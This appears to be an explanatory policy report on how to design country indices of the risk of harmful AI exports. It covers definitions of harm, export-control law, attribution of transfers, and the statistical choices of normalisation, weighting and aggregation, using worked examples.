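# Building Country Indices of the Risk of Harmful AI Exports

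## What an index of harmful AI exports would measure

A country index of harmful AI exports would give each state a single score for how likely it is to be a source of, or transit point for, harmful cross-border transfers of AI. These transfers include the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, trained models, surveillance software, spyware, and weapons that use AI. Governments already make rough judgements of this sort when they decide which countries can buy advanced chips freely and which need a licence. An index would replace these judgements with a published calculation that outsiders could check.

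Statisticians call such a score a composite indicator, or index: one number per country that combines several separate measures, each of them an indicator. The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the organisation wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its running example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, among them patents per head, telephones and years of schooling. The handbook sets out ten steps:

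1. Theoretical framework: define the thing to be measured and its parts.
2. Data selection: choose indicators that are relevant, sound and available for enough countries.
3. Missing data: estimate the gaps and record how reliable each estimate is.
4. Multivariate analysis: look at which indicators move together and which countries resemble each other.
5. Normalisation: put indicators with different units on one scale.
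6. Weighting and aggregation: decide how much each indicator counts, and combine them by a formula.
7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: recompute the index under other plausible choices and find which choice moves the ranks most.
8. Back to the data: trace each country's score to the indicators behind it.
9. Links to other indicators: compare the index with existing measures.
10. Visualisation: present the results clearly and accurately.

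Most of these steps are statistical, and a builder can borrow the methods from other fields. The exception is the first step, defining what the index measures. The OECD warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured" and leaves the definition to specialists in each subject.

There is no settled definition of a harmful AI export, and no established index scores countries on such exports. The closest existing index is probably the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, which covers AI surveillance in 176 countries. Its researchers asked which countries and companies supply the tools, but the index records which governments use them. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation from January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers by perceived risk. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, 18 allies faced almost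 no limits on buying advanced chips, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy none, and most other countries faced caps. These tiers rated countries as destinations, but an export index has to rate them as sources and transit points.

### Three meanings of "harmful"

The simplest definition counts a transfer as harmful if it breaks export law. Courts and agencies have already done the judging, but the index builder still has to decide whose law to use, and the two largest AI powers treat remote access differently. China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A month later the United States moved to control remote access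 to chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries.

Laws can also change when conduct does not. According to the GAO (the audit office of the US Congress), the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for the weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) of the most advanced AI models. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A builder who counted breaches of the written law would have seen one class of harmful export appear and then vanish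 in under two years. Judging each state only by its own statutes creates a worse problem, because a state with no export law has no breaches and so gets a perfect score. The builder can avoid this by holding every state to one reference law, such as the American one, but the index would then measure compliance with American policy.

Under a second definition, a sale is harmful if the buyer uses the product to abuse people, whether or not the seller had a licence. Spyware is the obvious case. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), a mapping of the spyware market for the Atlantic Council, describes how the Italian government used Graphite, a product of the Israeli company Paragon Solutions, to watch human rights defenders. The drawback of this definition is that somebody has to find out how buyers use the product and judge whether that use is abusive. The Carnegie Endowment declined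 to make that judgement, and its index does not separate legitimate from unlawful surveillance. Abuse may also come to light years after the sale, so the scores would lag behind the exports.

Under the third definition, a transfer is harmful if it spreads a dangerous capability, whoever receives it. Only this definition deals directly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer of such a model cannot choose its users or recall it after release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* notes that others can retrain a released model to get round its safeguards. To use this definition, the index builder needs a threshold for "dangerous". Download counts are a poor guide to setting it. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) find that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, account for about three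 quarters of open language model downloads.

The same event can count under one definition and disappear under another:

| Event | Breaks export law | Harm by the end user | Spreads a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, used for harmless research | Yes | No | Yes, if the computing power passes the threshold |
| Licensed spyware, used against journalists | No | Yes | Yes, if the tool passes the threshold |
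| Published weights of a very capable model, not yet misused | No | No | Yes |

The definition therefore largely determines which countries look risky. Under the legal definition, using American law, the main concern is countries through which chips might reach prohibited buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". None of the five is a leading developer of AI models. Under the end-user definition, at least for spyware, the list starts with Israel, India and Italy, where Graham and colleagues find a disproportionate share of the companies and people in the trade.

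If downloads of open models are a fair proxy for their spread, China ranks first under the capability definition and the United States second. Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, also puts Chinese models ahead, with 60.5% of open-weight use among research papers that rely on a single family of models. A capability threshold might narrow the gap, because Lambert and Brand find that the Chinese lead is smaller in measured performance than in downloads.

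### How far export law reaches AI models

For chips, the legal definition is mostly the firmest of the three, because a regulator can specify a chip's performance in a list. It is much less firm for algorithms, training data and models. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examines this difficulty in a background paper.

Export control lists name military goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Many states base their lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty states that agree on common entries. An AI model can fall under these lists as "software" or as "technology". Software needs a licence only if a list describes it by its technical parameters or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology needs one only if it is "required"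 for the listed item to reach its controlled level of performance. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are generally exempt from both controls. "Catch-all" controls also apply to unlisted items, but only for certain destinations and uses: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, or a military end use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

Brockmann then applies the tests to the parts of an AI system. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it will seldom count as "required" for any one weapon, even if the finished model does. The same is largely true of raw training data, but each round of selecting and labelling ties the data more closely to a purpose, and a data set that an arms manufacturer commissions for a targeting system may well meet the test. A trained model is fairly easy to classify if its developer built it for one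 narrow military task, but a model sold off the shelf for general use may escape control entirely and still end up inside a weapon.

States differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", so the same file can be a controlled export from one country but not from its neighbour. Files also cross borders without passing through customs, and SIPRI notes that authorities may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. A count of breaches would therefore reflect at least three things: how many harmful transfers happened, how strictly the state interprets its own rules, and how hard it looks for violations. A state that investigates a lot could easily score worse than one that does not investigate at all.

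Brockmann finds that states have not agreed on which military and security uses of AI are dangerous enough to need especially strict control, despite years of debate over autonomous weapons and over targeting systems such as Israel's Lavender. He suggests adding list entries for particular technologies, such as facial recognition, and publishing guidance on how each state applies the two tests. Either change would make legal status a better indicator.

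The gap is wide for open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* records that the American control on weights, while it existed, did not apply to them. The control also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had used more than the rule's threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The Chinese draft likewise excludes whatever developers have already released as open source or described in academic papers. A builder who adopts the legal definition is therefore choosing, for now, not to count the publication of weights.

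### Deliberate export and leakage

Whichever definition the index builder uses, a harmful transfer is either a deliberate export or leakage. In a deliberate export, the state makes the transfer itself, licenses it or knowingly allows it. Leakage happens despite the state's rules, through diversion, theft or transit.

Deliberate export and leakage have different causes. Deliberate export depends on supply capacity (how much relevant technology the country makes, holds or passes on), the government's willingness to allow its export, and demand from buyers who can order openly. Leakage also requires a supply of technology, which can be the country's own or goods passing through it. It also depends on exposure (how strongly and by how many routes harmful buyers seek technology through the country) and control weakness (how far law and enforcement fall short of stopping these buyers).

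A state can easily be at high risk of approving harmful exports and at low risk of letting them slip past its controls, or the reverse. For example, a country may have a large spyware industry, a government that likes the diplomatic favours spyware sales can bring, and a strict, well-staffed licensing office. The office reviews every sale and approves most of them, and very little is exported without its approval. A trading hub may make no advanced chips, and its government may not want them diverted, yet it has the ports, data centres and shell companies that a diverter needs.

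China shows how an indicator can mislead when an index doesn't separate leakage from deliberate export. The draft of October 2026 would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, and 23 of the 40 are in AI. The prohibitions include the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). These changes would raise China's score on any reasonable measure of legal strictness. But AsiaOne reports that the commerce ministry also said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry gives preventing misuse as one aim, citing malicious software that writes and alters itself, but much of the list protects technology that China wants to keep. Stricter law of this kind should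 reduce leakage, but it reveals little about what the government is willing to sell, and a good licensing system even helps a state choose its customers. Weak controls should therefore count only towards the leakage score, because including them in the deliberate-export score would make well-organised exporters look less risky than they are.

Whether a transfer is leakage or deliberate depends on what the government knew, which outsiders seldom see. The Bureau of Industry and Security intends to watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" of its rule, and these cases are hard to classify because the goods leave against the rules but officials knowingly let them go. A workable convention might be to count a transfer as leakage until someone has publicly documented the route, and as deliberate if the state leaves that route open for, say, a year afterwards. The one-year cutoff is arbitrary,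 but it spares coders from guessing at intentions case by case.

### Four targets behind the word "risk"

"Risk" can also refer to four different quantities, which people confuse without noticing. The first is the probability of at least one harmful transfer in a given period. The second is the expected volume of harmful transfers, measured in chips, copies or dollars. The third is severity, or how much harm a typical transfer does. The fourth is the quality of a state's controls, which is often the easiest to score because laws, unlike smuggling, are public.

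Suppose chip diversions in two states occur independently of each other at a steady average rate of λ a year. The probability of at least one diversion in a year is then 1 − e^(−λ).

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted diversions per year | 30 | 1 |
| Share that controls stop | 90% | 50% |
| Expected successes per year (λ) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Probability of at least one | 95% | 39% |
| Chips per success | 100 | 10,000 |
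| Expected chips per year | 300 | 5,000 |
| Typical end use | Missile design | Advertising |

State A is riskier by probability and, if missile design is the worse use, by severity. State B is riskier by volume and has much weaker controls. State A still has six times as many successful diversions because so many more people try. Real smuggling probably comes in bursts, as one network runs many shipments before the police break it up. For the same average number of events, bursts lower the probability of at least one, which makes the first target differ even more from the second.

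The OECD warns that index builders too often mix inputs with outputs, for example by adding research spending to the number of new products in an innovation index. In an index of harmful AI exports, export laws and inspectors are inputs and harmful transfers are the output, so averaging them would neither forecast transfers nor grade a country's controls. The OECD also advises scaling variables by population, income or trade so that large and small countries compare fairly. Scaling suits a measure of the share of shipments that are diverted, but it would distort a measure of total volume, since the world's largest chip exporter may matter most because of its size.

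An index that estimates a likelihood has to define an event, a threshold and a period. Without them, "the likelihood of harmful AI exports from Malaysia" has no definite value. If there is no threshold, a single smuggled chip counts, and every country with an electronics trade scores close to 100%. The American rule of November 2026 supplies most of a usable definition. According to Morrison Foerster, remote computing becomes "significant" under the rule above 12 million units of total processing performance, an American measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip rated at about 15,800 units. The rule adds together data centres that operators have linked to work as one, so splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid the threshold. The event to forecast could then be that, during 2027,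 at least one data centre in the country supplies more than the threshold amount of computing, without the required licence, to a company with its headquarters in an arms-embargoed state. Two people with the same evidence could agree on whether that had happened.

### Which state gets the count

Even when an index defines a harmful export precisely, it still needs a rule for assigning each one to a country. Suppose a company based in Singapore rents out servers in Malaysia to a customer in China, and the servers contain American-designed chips that arrived through Thailand. The index's builder could assign the transfer to Singapore, where the company is based, to Malaysia, where the servers are, or to Thailand, which the chips passed through. Part of this example resembles suspicions reported by McQue (2026) in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*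 that Megaspeed International, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

Regulators combine rules based on headquarters and destination to suit their purpose. When the Bureau of Industry and Security decides who may not rent computing power, it looks at where the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, wherever the data centre is. For its five diversion-risk countries, it looks at where the chips are headed, but exempts buyers with an American headquarters or parent if the exporter reports the sale.

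Models are usually assigned to the country where their developer is headquartered, because a file has no physical point of export. Lambert and Brand use this method and call it "an imperfect proxy". Their list puts AI21 Labs, which began in Israel, among the American developers, and Hugging Face, a company based in New York with French founders, among the European ones. This hardly matters in their three-way comparison, but it would in an index that listed Israel separately.

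Spyware is the hardest case because sellers structure their companies partly to defeat attribution. *Mythical Beasts*, a follow-up on middlemen by Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026), traces two purchases by Bangladesh, which bans direct trade with Israel. In 2018 the country bought Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought from Passitora, a reseller for the Intellexa group, through Toru Group, a Swiss company that operated out of the British Virgin Islands. An index based on where technology is made would count the 2018 sale against Israel, while one based on transit would count it against Hungary and Thailand. Roberts and colleagues describe some states as "stepping stone" jurisdictions, whose loose rules attract such companies. An index based on company headquarters would miss most of what those states contribute. An index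 could also count the countries where investors are based. The United States now has 31 spyware investors, the most of any country in the data of Graham and colleagues, and one American firm invested in Candiru, an Israeli vendor that Washington had blacklisted in 2021.

An index could record every role in each event (maker, seller, server, transit, finance) and publish a separate count for each role. The counts would add up to more than the number of events, which is fine if the score measures involvement but misleading if readers take it as a share of the blame. Separate counts would not correct for uneven evidence. Graham and colleagues found full company histories in the public registries of Czechia and the United Kingdom, but little or nothing in those of Israel, India, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and the British Virgin Islands. Any rule that starts from company records will therefore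 make it easier to link a seller to a country that keeps good records.

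## How choices of indicators, weights and formulas decide the ranking

Suppose someone building an index has defined harm and chosen a rule for assigning transfers to countries, and now wants to rank three invented countries by their risk of leakage. Each country has separate scores for supply capacity, exposure and control weakness, from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more risk. Country A makes a lot of chips and polices them strictly. Country B scores near the middle on all three measures. Country C has few chips and almost no enforcement.

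| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply capacity | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| Exposure | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Control weakness | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Average, equal weights | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Average, half the weight on capacity | 60 | 50 | 42.5 |
| Average, half the weight on control weakness | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 36 | 50 | 42 |

The geometric mean in the last row multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. An ordinary average with equal weights produces a tie. A ranks as the riskiest country with extra weight on capacity, C with extra weight on control weakness, and B with the geometric mean. B comes last if the builder drops exposure and puts 53% of the weight on capacity and 47% on control weakness, which gives A a score of 52, B 50 and C 53. A builder could therefore put a chosen country at the top using the same data, without falsifying anything.

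### Choosing indicators

The OECD advises builders to start from what they want to measure, regardless of what data exist. This is hard for AI exports, because smuggling routes are harder to find than statutes. Some builders give more weight to indicators with better data, but the OECD points out that this favours whatever is easiest to count. In an export index, it would probably favour written law over enforcement.

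Effect indicators should agree with one another because they share a common cause. If three assessors independently rate how easily smugglers can bribe the officials at a port, the ratings should rise and fall together, because actual bribery drives all three. An assessor whose ratings don't track the others is probably making mistakes or rating something else. Cause indicators need not agree, because they jointly make up the concept. The number of chips in a country, the ease of registering a shell company there and the shortage of licensing officers all add to the risk of leakage, but a country with many chips need not be short of officers.

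Correlation tests suit only effect indicators. A common one is Cronbach's alpha, which for k standardised indicators with an average correlation of r equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Three assessors whose ratings correlate at 0.7 on average give an alpha of 0.875, a good sign that they are rating the same thing. Latent-variable models, which estimate a hidden quantity from several noisy ratings, rest on the same idea. Three cause indicators could have an alpha near zero and still all belong in the index. Dropping the chip count because it didn't correlate with the shortage of officers would leave out part of what makes a country risky. The OECD handbook covers these tests at length but leaves the relation between cause and effect indicators to future editions. An export index would consist mostly of cause indicators, with effect indicators inside some components, such as several expert ratings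 of one customs service.

Double counting arises when two indicators measure the same thing. If their weights are w₁ and w₂, that thing's total weight is w₁ + w₂. Suppose an index has five equally weighted indicators, and three of them are the AI chips in a country, its chip imports and the power supply of its data centres. Supply capacity then has about 60% of the weight, whether or not the builder intended this. The same thing happens in *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance*, whose index gives equal weight to 166 indicators. The environment gets 34% of the total weight because 57 of the indicators concern it. Builders can avoid double counting by first averaging related indicators into components and then weighting the components.

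A high correlation between two indicators does not prove that they count the same thing twice. In an index of business use of the internet, the OECD found a correlation of 0.88 between the share of firms that were online and the share that had a website, but still considered it an open question whether the two indicators should get less weight. An export index would raise the same question about laws and inspectors. Rich countries may tend to have both, so the two would correlate strongly, but a leakage score must be able to identify the few states that have strict laws and no inspectors.

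### Putting indicators on one scale

Chips, inspectors and expert ratings come in different units, and two formulas are standard for converting them:

- Min-max: (x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)
- Z-score: (x − mean) / standard deviation

Min-max scores range from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 if multiplied by 100. Z-scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Neither min-max scaling nor z-scores handle outliers well. Suppose five countries hold 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 10 million AI chips. On a 0–100 scale, min-max gives them 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 100. Z-scores put the first four at about −0.5 and the last at 2. Both formulas only shift and stretch the original numbers, so the four small holders get nearly identical scores and the indicator does little more than separate the largest holder from the rest. Taking logarithms first gives min-max scores of 0,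 10, 16, 20 and 100. Another remedy is to trim extreme values, as the Environmental Sustainability Index does by setting any value below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th to the nearer of the two.

Whether to take logarithms of chip counts depends on which kind of risk the index estimates. If it estimates the volume of diverted chips, the builder should keep the raw counts, because the largest country's lead is real. Logarithms are more accurate for estimating the probability of at least one diversion, since a country with 40,000 chips may be nearly as risky as one with 10 million.

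Min-max also exaggerates small differences. If every country's control rating falls between 70 and 75, the formula stretches those five points over the whole scale, so a difference that may be coding noise counts as much as the gap between 10,000 chips and 10 million. And because the scale depends on the highest and lowest values, a country's score can change even when the country itself hasn't. If the largest holder doubles its stock, every other holder's capacity score falls. Fixing the bounds in advance solves this, but the bounds then act as hidden weights. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, a critique from inside the World Bank, Ravallion (2011) notes that the effective weights in the UN's Human Development Index have shifted because its publishers changed the bounds.

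Some index builders divide each country's value by the leading country's, which works only for quantities with a true zero. The OECD gives an example in which a country's score rises over a year if temperature is measured in Celsius but falls if it is measured in Fahrenheit. Expert ratings also lack a true zero. A rating of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 40% of the maximum, but the equivalent rating of 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 is only 25%.

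Some indices replace values with ranks. The World Bank's Doing Business index, for example, averaged each country's ranks on ten components. Using ranks prevents outliers from distorting the results, but it discards the size of the gaps between countries. Ravallion points out that it also makes it hard to tell how much weight the original variables have. That weight depends on how tightly countries cluster, so where many countries have similar values, a trivial reform can lift a country twenty places.

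### Setting the weights

Most composite indices use equal weights. This apparently neutral choice can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement about what matters, as the OECD notes. In the example of countries A, B and C, equal weights imply that ten extra points of control weakness are exactly as bad as ten extra points of capacity. That may be true, but the index's builder needs a reason to think so.

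Under budget allocation, each expert gets a fixed number of points, say 100, to divide among the indicators, and the builder averages the results. The OECD finds that the method works for up to ten or twelve indicators, and that experts start to contradict themselves when there are more. Experts may also give points to whatever they think governments are neglecting, even if other indicators contribute more to risk. For example, a panel that met just after a chip-smuggling scandal would probably put too much weight on customs.

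Principal components analysis derives the weights from the data. It finds the combination of indicators that varies most across countries, then the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The builder keeps the first few combinations and weights each indicator by how closely it follows them. For the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index, four combinations capture 87% of the variation among 23 countries. The OECD stresses that such weights only correct for overlap and do not measure importance. An indicator that moves independently of the rest gets little weight, and if no indicators correlate, the method yields no weights. Ravallion objects that the method makes sense only if every indicator is a proxy for the same hidden quantity. In an export index, tolerance of shell companies might have little to do with a country's wealth or industry, so principal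 components analysis could give it almost no weight.

"Benefit of the doubt" weighting lets each country have the weights that suit it best. For a performance index, where high scores are good, country c's score is the largest value that any set of weights can give to

(weighted sum for c) / (highest weighted sum that any country gets with the same weights).

The method gives each country the weights that favour it most, with a maximum score of 1, so no government can complain that the weights are unfair to it. The drawback, according to the OECD, is that many countries are likely to reach the maximum. All three invented countries do if the builder first turns each risk score into a safety score by subtracting it from 100. A scores 1 with all the weight on controls, C with all the weight on capacity, and B with the 53–47 split that made it the least risky of the three, so the index no longer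 ranks them. The method is also a poor fit for measuring risk, because it lets a state with dangerous ports and no enforcement choose to have neither count.

Index builders can limit how much each weight can vary. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* does this for 393 towns and cities. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* has experts set a minimum and a maximum for each weight, and a computer then picks the weights within those limits that separate the cases most sharply. The limits rule out absurd weights, but spreading countries further apart doesn't measure their risk any better, and governments might read the wider gaps as stronger evidence.

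### Trade-off rates and influence

People who assign points to indicators generally think they are stating how important each one is. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, show that this is a mistake when the formula is a weighted average:

Score = w₁ × capacity + w₂ × exposure + w₃ × control weakness

If capacity falls by one point, control weakness has to rise by w₁/w₃ points to keep the score the same. The ratio of two weights is therefore an exchange rate. Ravallion adds that this rate is usually hidden, because the published weights apply to rescaled scores rather than the original units. Suppose chip stocks run from 0 to 10 million and the number of inspectors from 0 to 500. With min-max scaling and equal weights, one extra inspector offsets 20,000 extra chips. Nobody chose that figure, which follows from the largest values in the sample.

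An indicator's influence on the ranking depends on how much it varies across countries, as well as its weight. Take two independent indicators with equal weights and standard deviations of 30 and 10. The variance of their average is 0.5² × 30² + 0.5² × 10² = 225 + 25 = 250. The first indicator accounts for 225/250, or 90%, of the variance, and the second for 10%. Weights of 25% and 75% would give them equal influence, but one point on the second would then count as much as three on the first. It is reasonable to want a point to count the same on either indicator, and also to want the indicators to have equal influence, but a builder can have both only if the indicators vary equally.

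Z-scores give indicators equal standard deviations, but correlations between indicators can still make their influence on the overall score unequal. Paruolo and his co-authors imagine a dean who rates staff on standardised scores for publications, teaching and administration, weighted equally. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications correlate with neither. The squared correlation with the overall score is 0.66 for both teaching and administration but only 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications, although all three have the same weight.

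Paruolo and colleagues measure each indicator's influence in real indices with Karl Pearson's correlation ratio, which is the share of the variance in the final score that would disappear, on average, if that indicator were fixed. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also captures curved relationships. The shares can add up to more than 100% because correlated indicators carry some of the same information. The 2009 Human Development Index gave life expectancy a weight of 33% and school enrolment 11%, yet the ratio was about 80% for both. In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same weight, but fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the variance and fixing the other less than a tenth.

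Changing the weights often can't repair this. Paruolo and colleagues tried it on five indices, and for four of them no set of positive weights would have produced the influence that the builders had announced. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem in the Resource Governance Index, which covers oil, gas and mining in 58 countries. Its builders gave reporting practices twice the weight of each other component, but reporting practices had only about a tenth more influence than the next component, safeguards and quality controls, because the two are correlated. To give reporting practices twice the influence, the builders would have needed a negative weight on safeguards, so that better safeguards lowered a country's score.

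Negative correlations are worse. The Good Country Index, which rates what 125 countries contribute to the rest of the world, weights its seven components equally. Becker and colleagues found that peace and security had under 2% of the total influence, instead of the intended 14%, because countries that did well on it tended to do badly on the other six. An index of AI leakage could easily have this problem. States with advanced chip industries probably tend to have stricter export controls, as A does, while states like C have neither. Averaging then cancels out the differences that matter, which is how A, B and C all scored 50.

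Equal influence is not always the right goal. If every country's controls were equally weak, controls would have no influence on the ranking, yet improving them might still prevent more smuggling than anything else. A builder with good evidence on what causes leakage should use it to set the exchange rates between components, and use the correlation ratio to check whether one component dominates the ranking unintentionally. Becker and colleagues similarly warn against applying their own optimised weights blindly.

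### Adding or multiplying

A weighted average is fully compensatory, meaning that a good score on one indicator can make up for a bad score on any other at a constant rate. The geometric mean limits this compensation. It raises each score to the power of its weight, with weights that add up to 1, and multiplies the results, so equal weights on three indicators give the cube root of their product. In an OECD example of a performance index, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's weak scores by one point increases its geometric mean by 19%, compared with 4% for a one-point improvement in the second country.

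In a performance index, multiplying the indicators therefore lowers the ranking of a country with uneven scores. In a risk index, where low scores are good, it makes such a country look safer. Country A's score drops from 50 to 36 because its control weakness is only 10, and the balanced country B becomes the riskiest. A builder who copied the geometric mean from a development index to be strict about weak spots would end up being lenient about them.

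There is still a good argument for multiplying, because a diverter needs something to steal, a route to it and a gap in the controls, all at once. Halving either the number of attempts or the share that succeed halves the expected number of diversions. Adding the scores ignores this. Consider a country with nothing to export or pass on, many interested smugglers and very weak enforcement, with scores of 0, 90 and 90. Its average is 60, which ranks it as riskier than A, B or C. Its geometric mean is 0, which is correct because the country has nothing to divert.

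But a score of zero rarely means that a country has nothing. Min-max scaling gives zero to whichever country has the least, even if that is 10,000 chips, and multiplying the scores then makes its overall risk score zero. Small errors in scores near zero also change the geometric mean a lot. If the country with two scores of 90 has a capacity score of 1, its geometric mean is 20; if the capacity score is 5, the mean is 34. The ordinary average rises only from 60.3 to 61.7. Small transit states are likely to have poor capacity data, so errors would occur in these low scores.

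Multiplying also requires scales with a true zero, which expert ratings lack. Suppose country X scores 80 for capacity and 10 for control weakness, and country Y scores 25 and 40. The products are 800 and 1,000, so Y ranks as riskier. If the experts had rated control weakness on a scale that started ten points higher, the products would be 1,600 and 1,250, and X would rank as riskier. This shift would not change the order of the countries' average scores.

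Ravallion also objects that multiplying gives a country with a very low score on one component little credit for improving another. The Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010, and Zimbabwe's income was so low that extra life expectancy then hardly affected its score. Ravallion calculated that Zimbabweans would have had to live for more than 150 years on average to catch up with the next-lowest country. The formula implicitly valued an extra year of life at about 50 cents in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries, which most people find repugnant in a measure of human welfare. In a leakage index, a country with hardly any chips would likewise get little credit for better customs. This seems right, since its customs officers have few chips to stop, but it leaves the country with no incentive to prepare before the data centres arrive.

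A third family of formulas allows no compensation. It treats indicators as voters and countries as candidates. The OECD gives an example in which 21 indicators rank four countries, a, b, c and d. Country a comes first on eight indicators, more than any other country, but last on the other thirteen. If each country gets points for its place on every indicator, b wins. If countries are compared in pairs, and the one ahead on more indicators wins each comparison, c wins. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule satisfies every reasonable requirement, and the result also applies to indices. Voting rules have another drawback for exports. They use only the order of the countries, so a country with a thousand times as many chips as the next country ranks only one place ahead of it.

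An index can combine its indicators in different ways, multiplying them where several conditions must all hold and adding them where any of several routes will do. Export controls, for example, need both law and enforcement. If a state's export law covers 80% of the relevant goods and its officers check 10% of the covered shipments, its controls reach about 8% of the trade, but averaging the two figures would give 45%. A smuggler who loses access to shell companies can turn to false labels or rented servers, so the index should add the contributions of all three to exposure.

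### One score or a dashboard

Ravallion calls most country indices "mashups" because their producers choose the variables and weights, limited only by the available data. Gross domestic product (GDP) is also a composite, but its formula comes from economic theory and its weights from market prices. There is no comparable theory for deciding how many chips should count as much as one inspector. An index of harmful AI exports would therefore be a mashup, except in parts where the formula follows from how the harm occurs, such as multiplying the number of attempts by the share that succeed.

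Changing an index's weights can greatly alter the decisions based on it even when the scores barely change. Builders often defend their weights by showing that other weights give nearly the same scores, but this can prove little. Ravallion's example is the World Bank's index of poor countries' policies, which the Bank uses to allocate cheap loans. One version of the index weights four groups of policies equally, and another gives most of the weight to governance. The two correlate at 0.96. But the Bank's lending formula magnifies small differences, and Ravallion estimated that moving from equal weights to the governance-heavy version would change the allocation by at least 20% for 31 of the 77 borrowers. The effect would be more abrupt if a government used scores to put countries into export-licensing tiers, because a difference of half a point could decide whether a country could buy advanced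 chips freely.

Ravallion also doubts that a single score helps anyone decide what to do. Countries A and C both score 50, but a government trying to reduce leakage might ask manufacturers in A to track their shipments, while in C it might pay for customs training. The difference between the two countries is visible in the separate scores but not in the average. Ravallion therefore argues for a dashboard, a set of component scores that the publisher doesn't combine. He thinks a mashup adds no new facts to the data it combines.

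The OECD handbook says that there is no objective way to set weights, but that a composite can still be worthwhile if the builder states its purpose, publishes every step and tests the result. It treats an index as a way to start a discussion, and says readers should be able to break the score down into its parts. It also reports the argument, made by supporters of aggregation, that a single figure attracts journalists, whose coverage then draws ministers' attention. Alkire, in *Measures of Human Development*, gives similar reasons for the spread of international indices, which institutions create to attract policymakers' attention, expose poor performance and encourage improvement.

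A dashboard also involves weights, because an official who has to grant or refuse a licence will combine the three scores somehow, with weights that nobody else can see. If the weights are published, a country that objects can at least dispute them. This seems a better argument for composites than the publicity they attract, because it applies even if no newspaper reports the ranking.

The two camps partly agree. Saisana and Saltelli helped write the OECD handbook, but their later work with Paruolo advises against combining components that strongly trade off against each other. Becker and colleagues also favour a scoreboard when components correlate negatively. Ravallion would keep composites, but with clearer warnings, broad groups of countries instead of exact ranks, and websites where readers can set their own weights, as they can for the OECD's Better Life Index.

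For AI exports, the argument for separate scores is strongest at the top level, between leakage and deliberate export. A builder can combine supply capacity, exposure and control weakness into a leakage score in a principled way because they belong to one causal chain. No such chain links leakage to deliberate export, so merging them would mean deciding how many smuggled chips are as bad as one licensed sale of spyware to a police state. Governments that disagree about that political judgement could still agree on the two scores.

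## Records of AI chips, models, surveillance tools and weapons crossing borders

Scores for leakage and deliberate export need data on actual transfers, and nobody keeps a global register of these. Customs offices log goods by tariff code, prosecutors describe individual cases, websites count downloads, and researchers list the companies that sell spyware. Chips have the best records because they are physical goods with a price, but the most detailed estimate of how many reached China illegally has an upper bound more than five times its lower bound.

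### Estimates of chip smuggling

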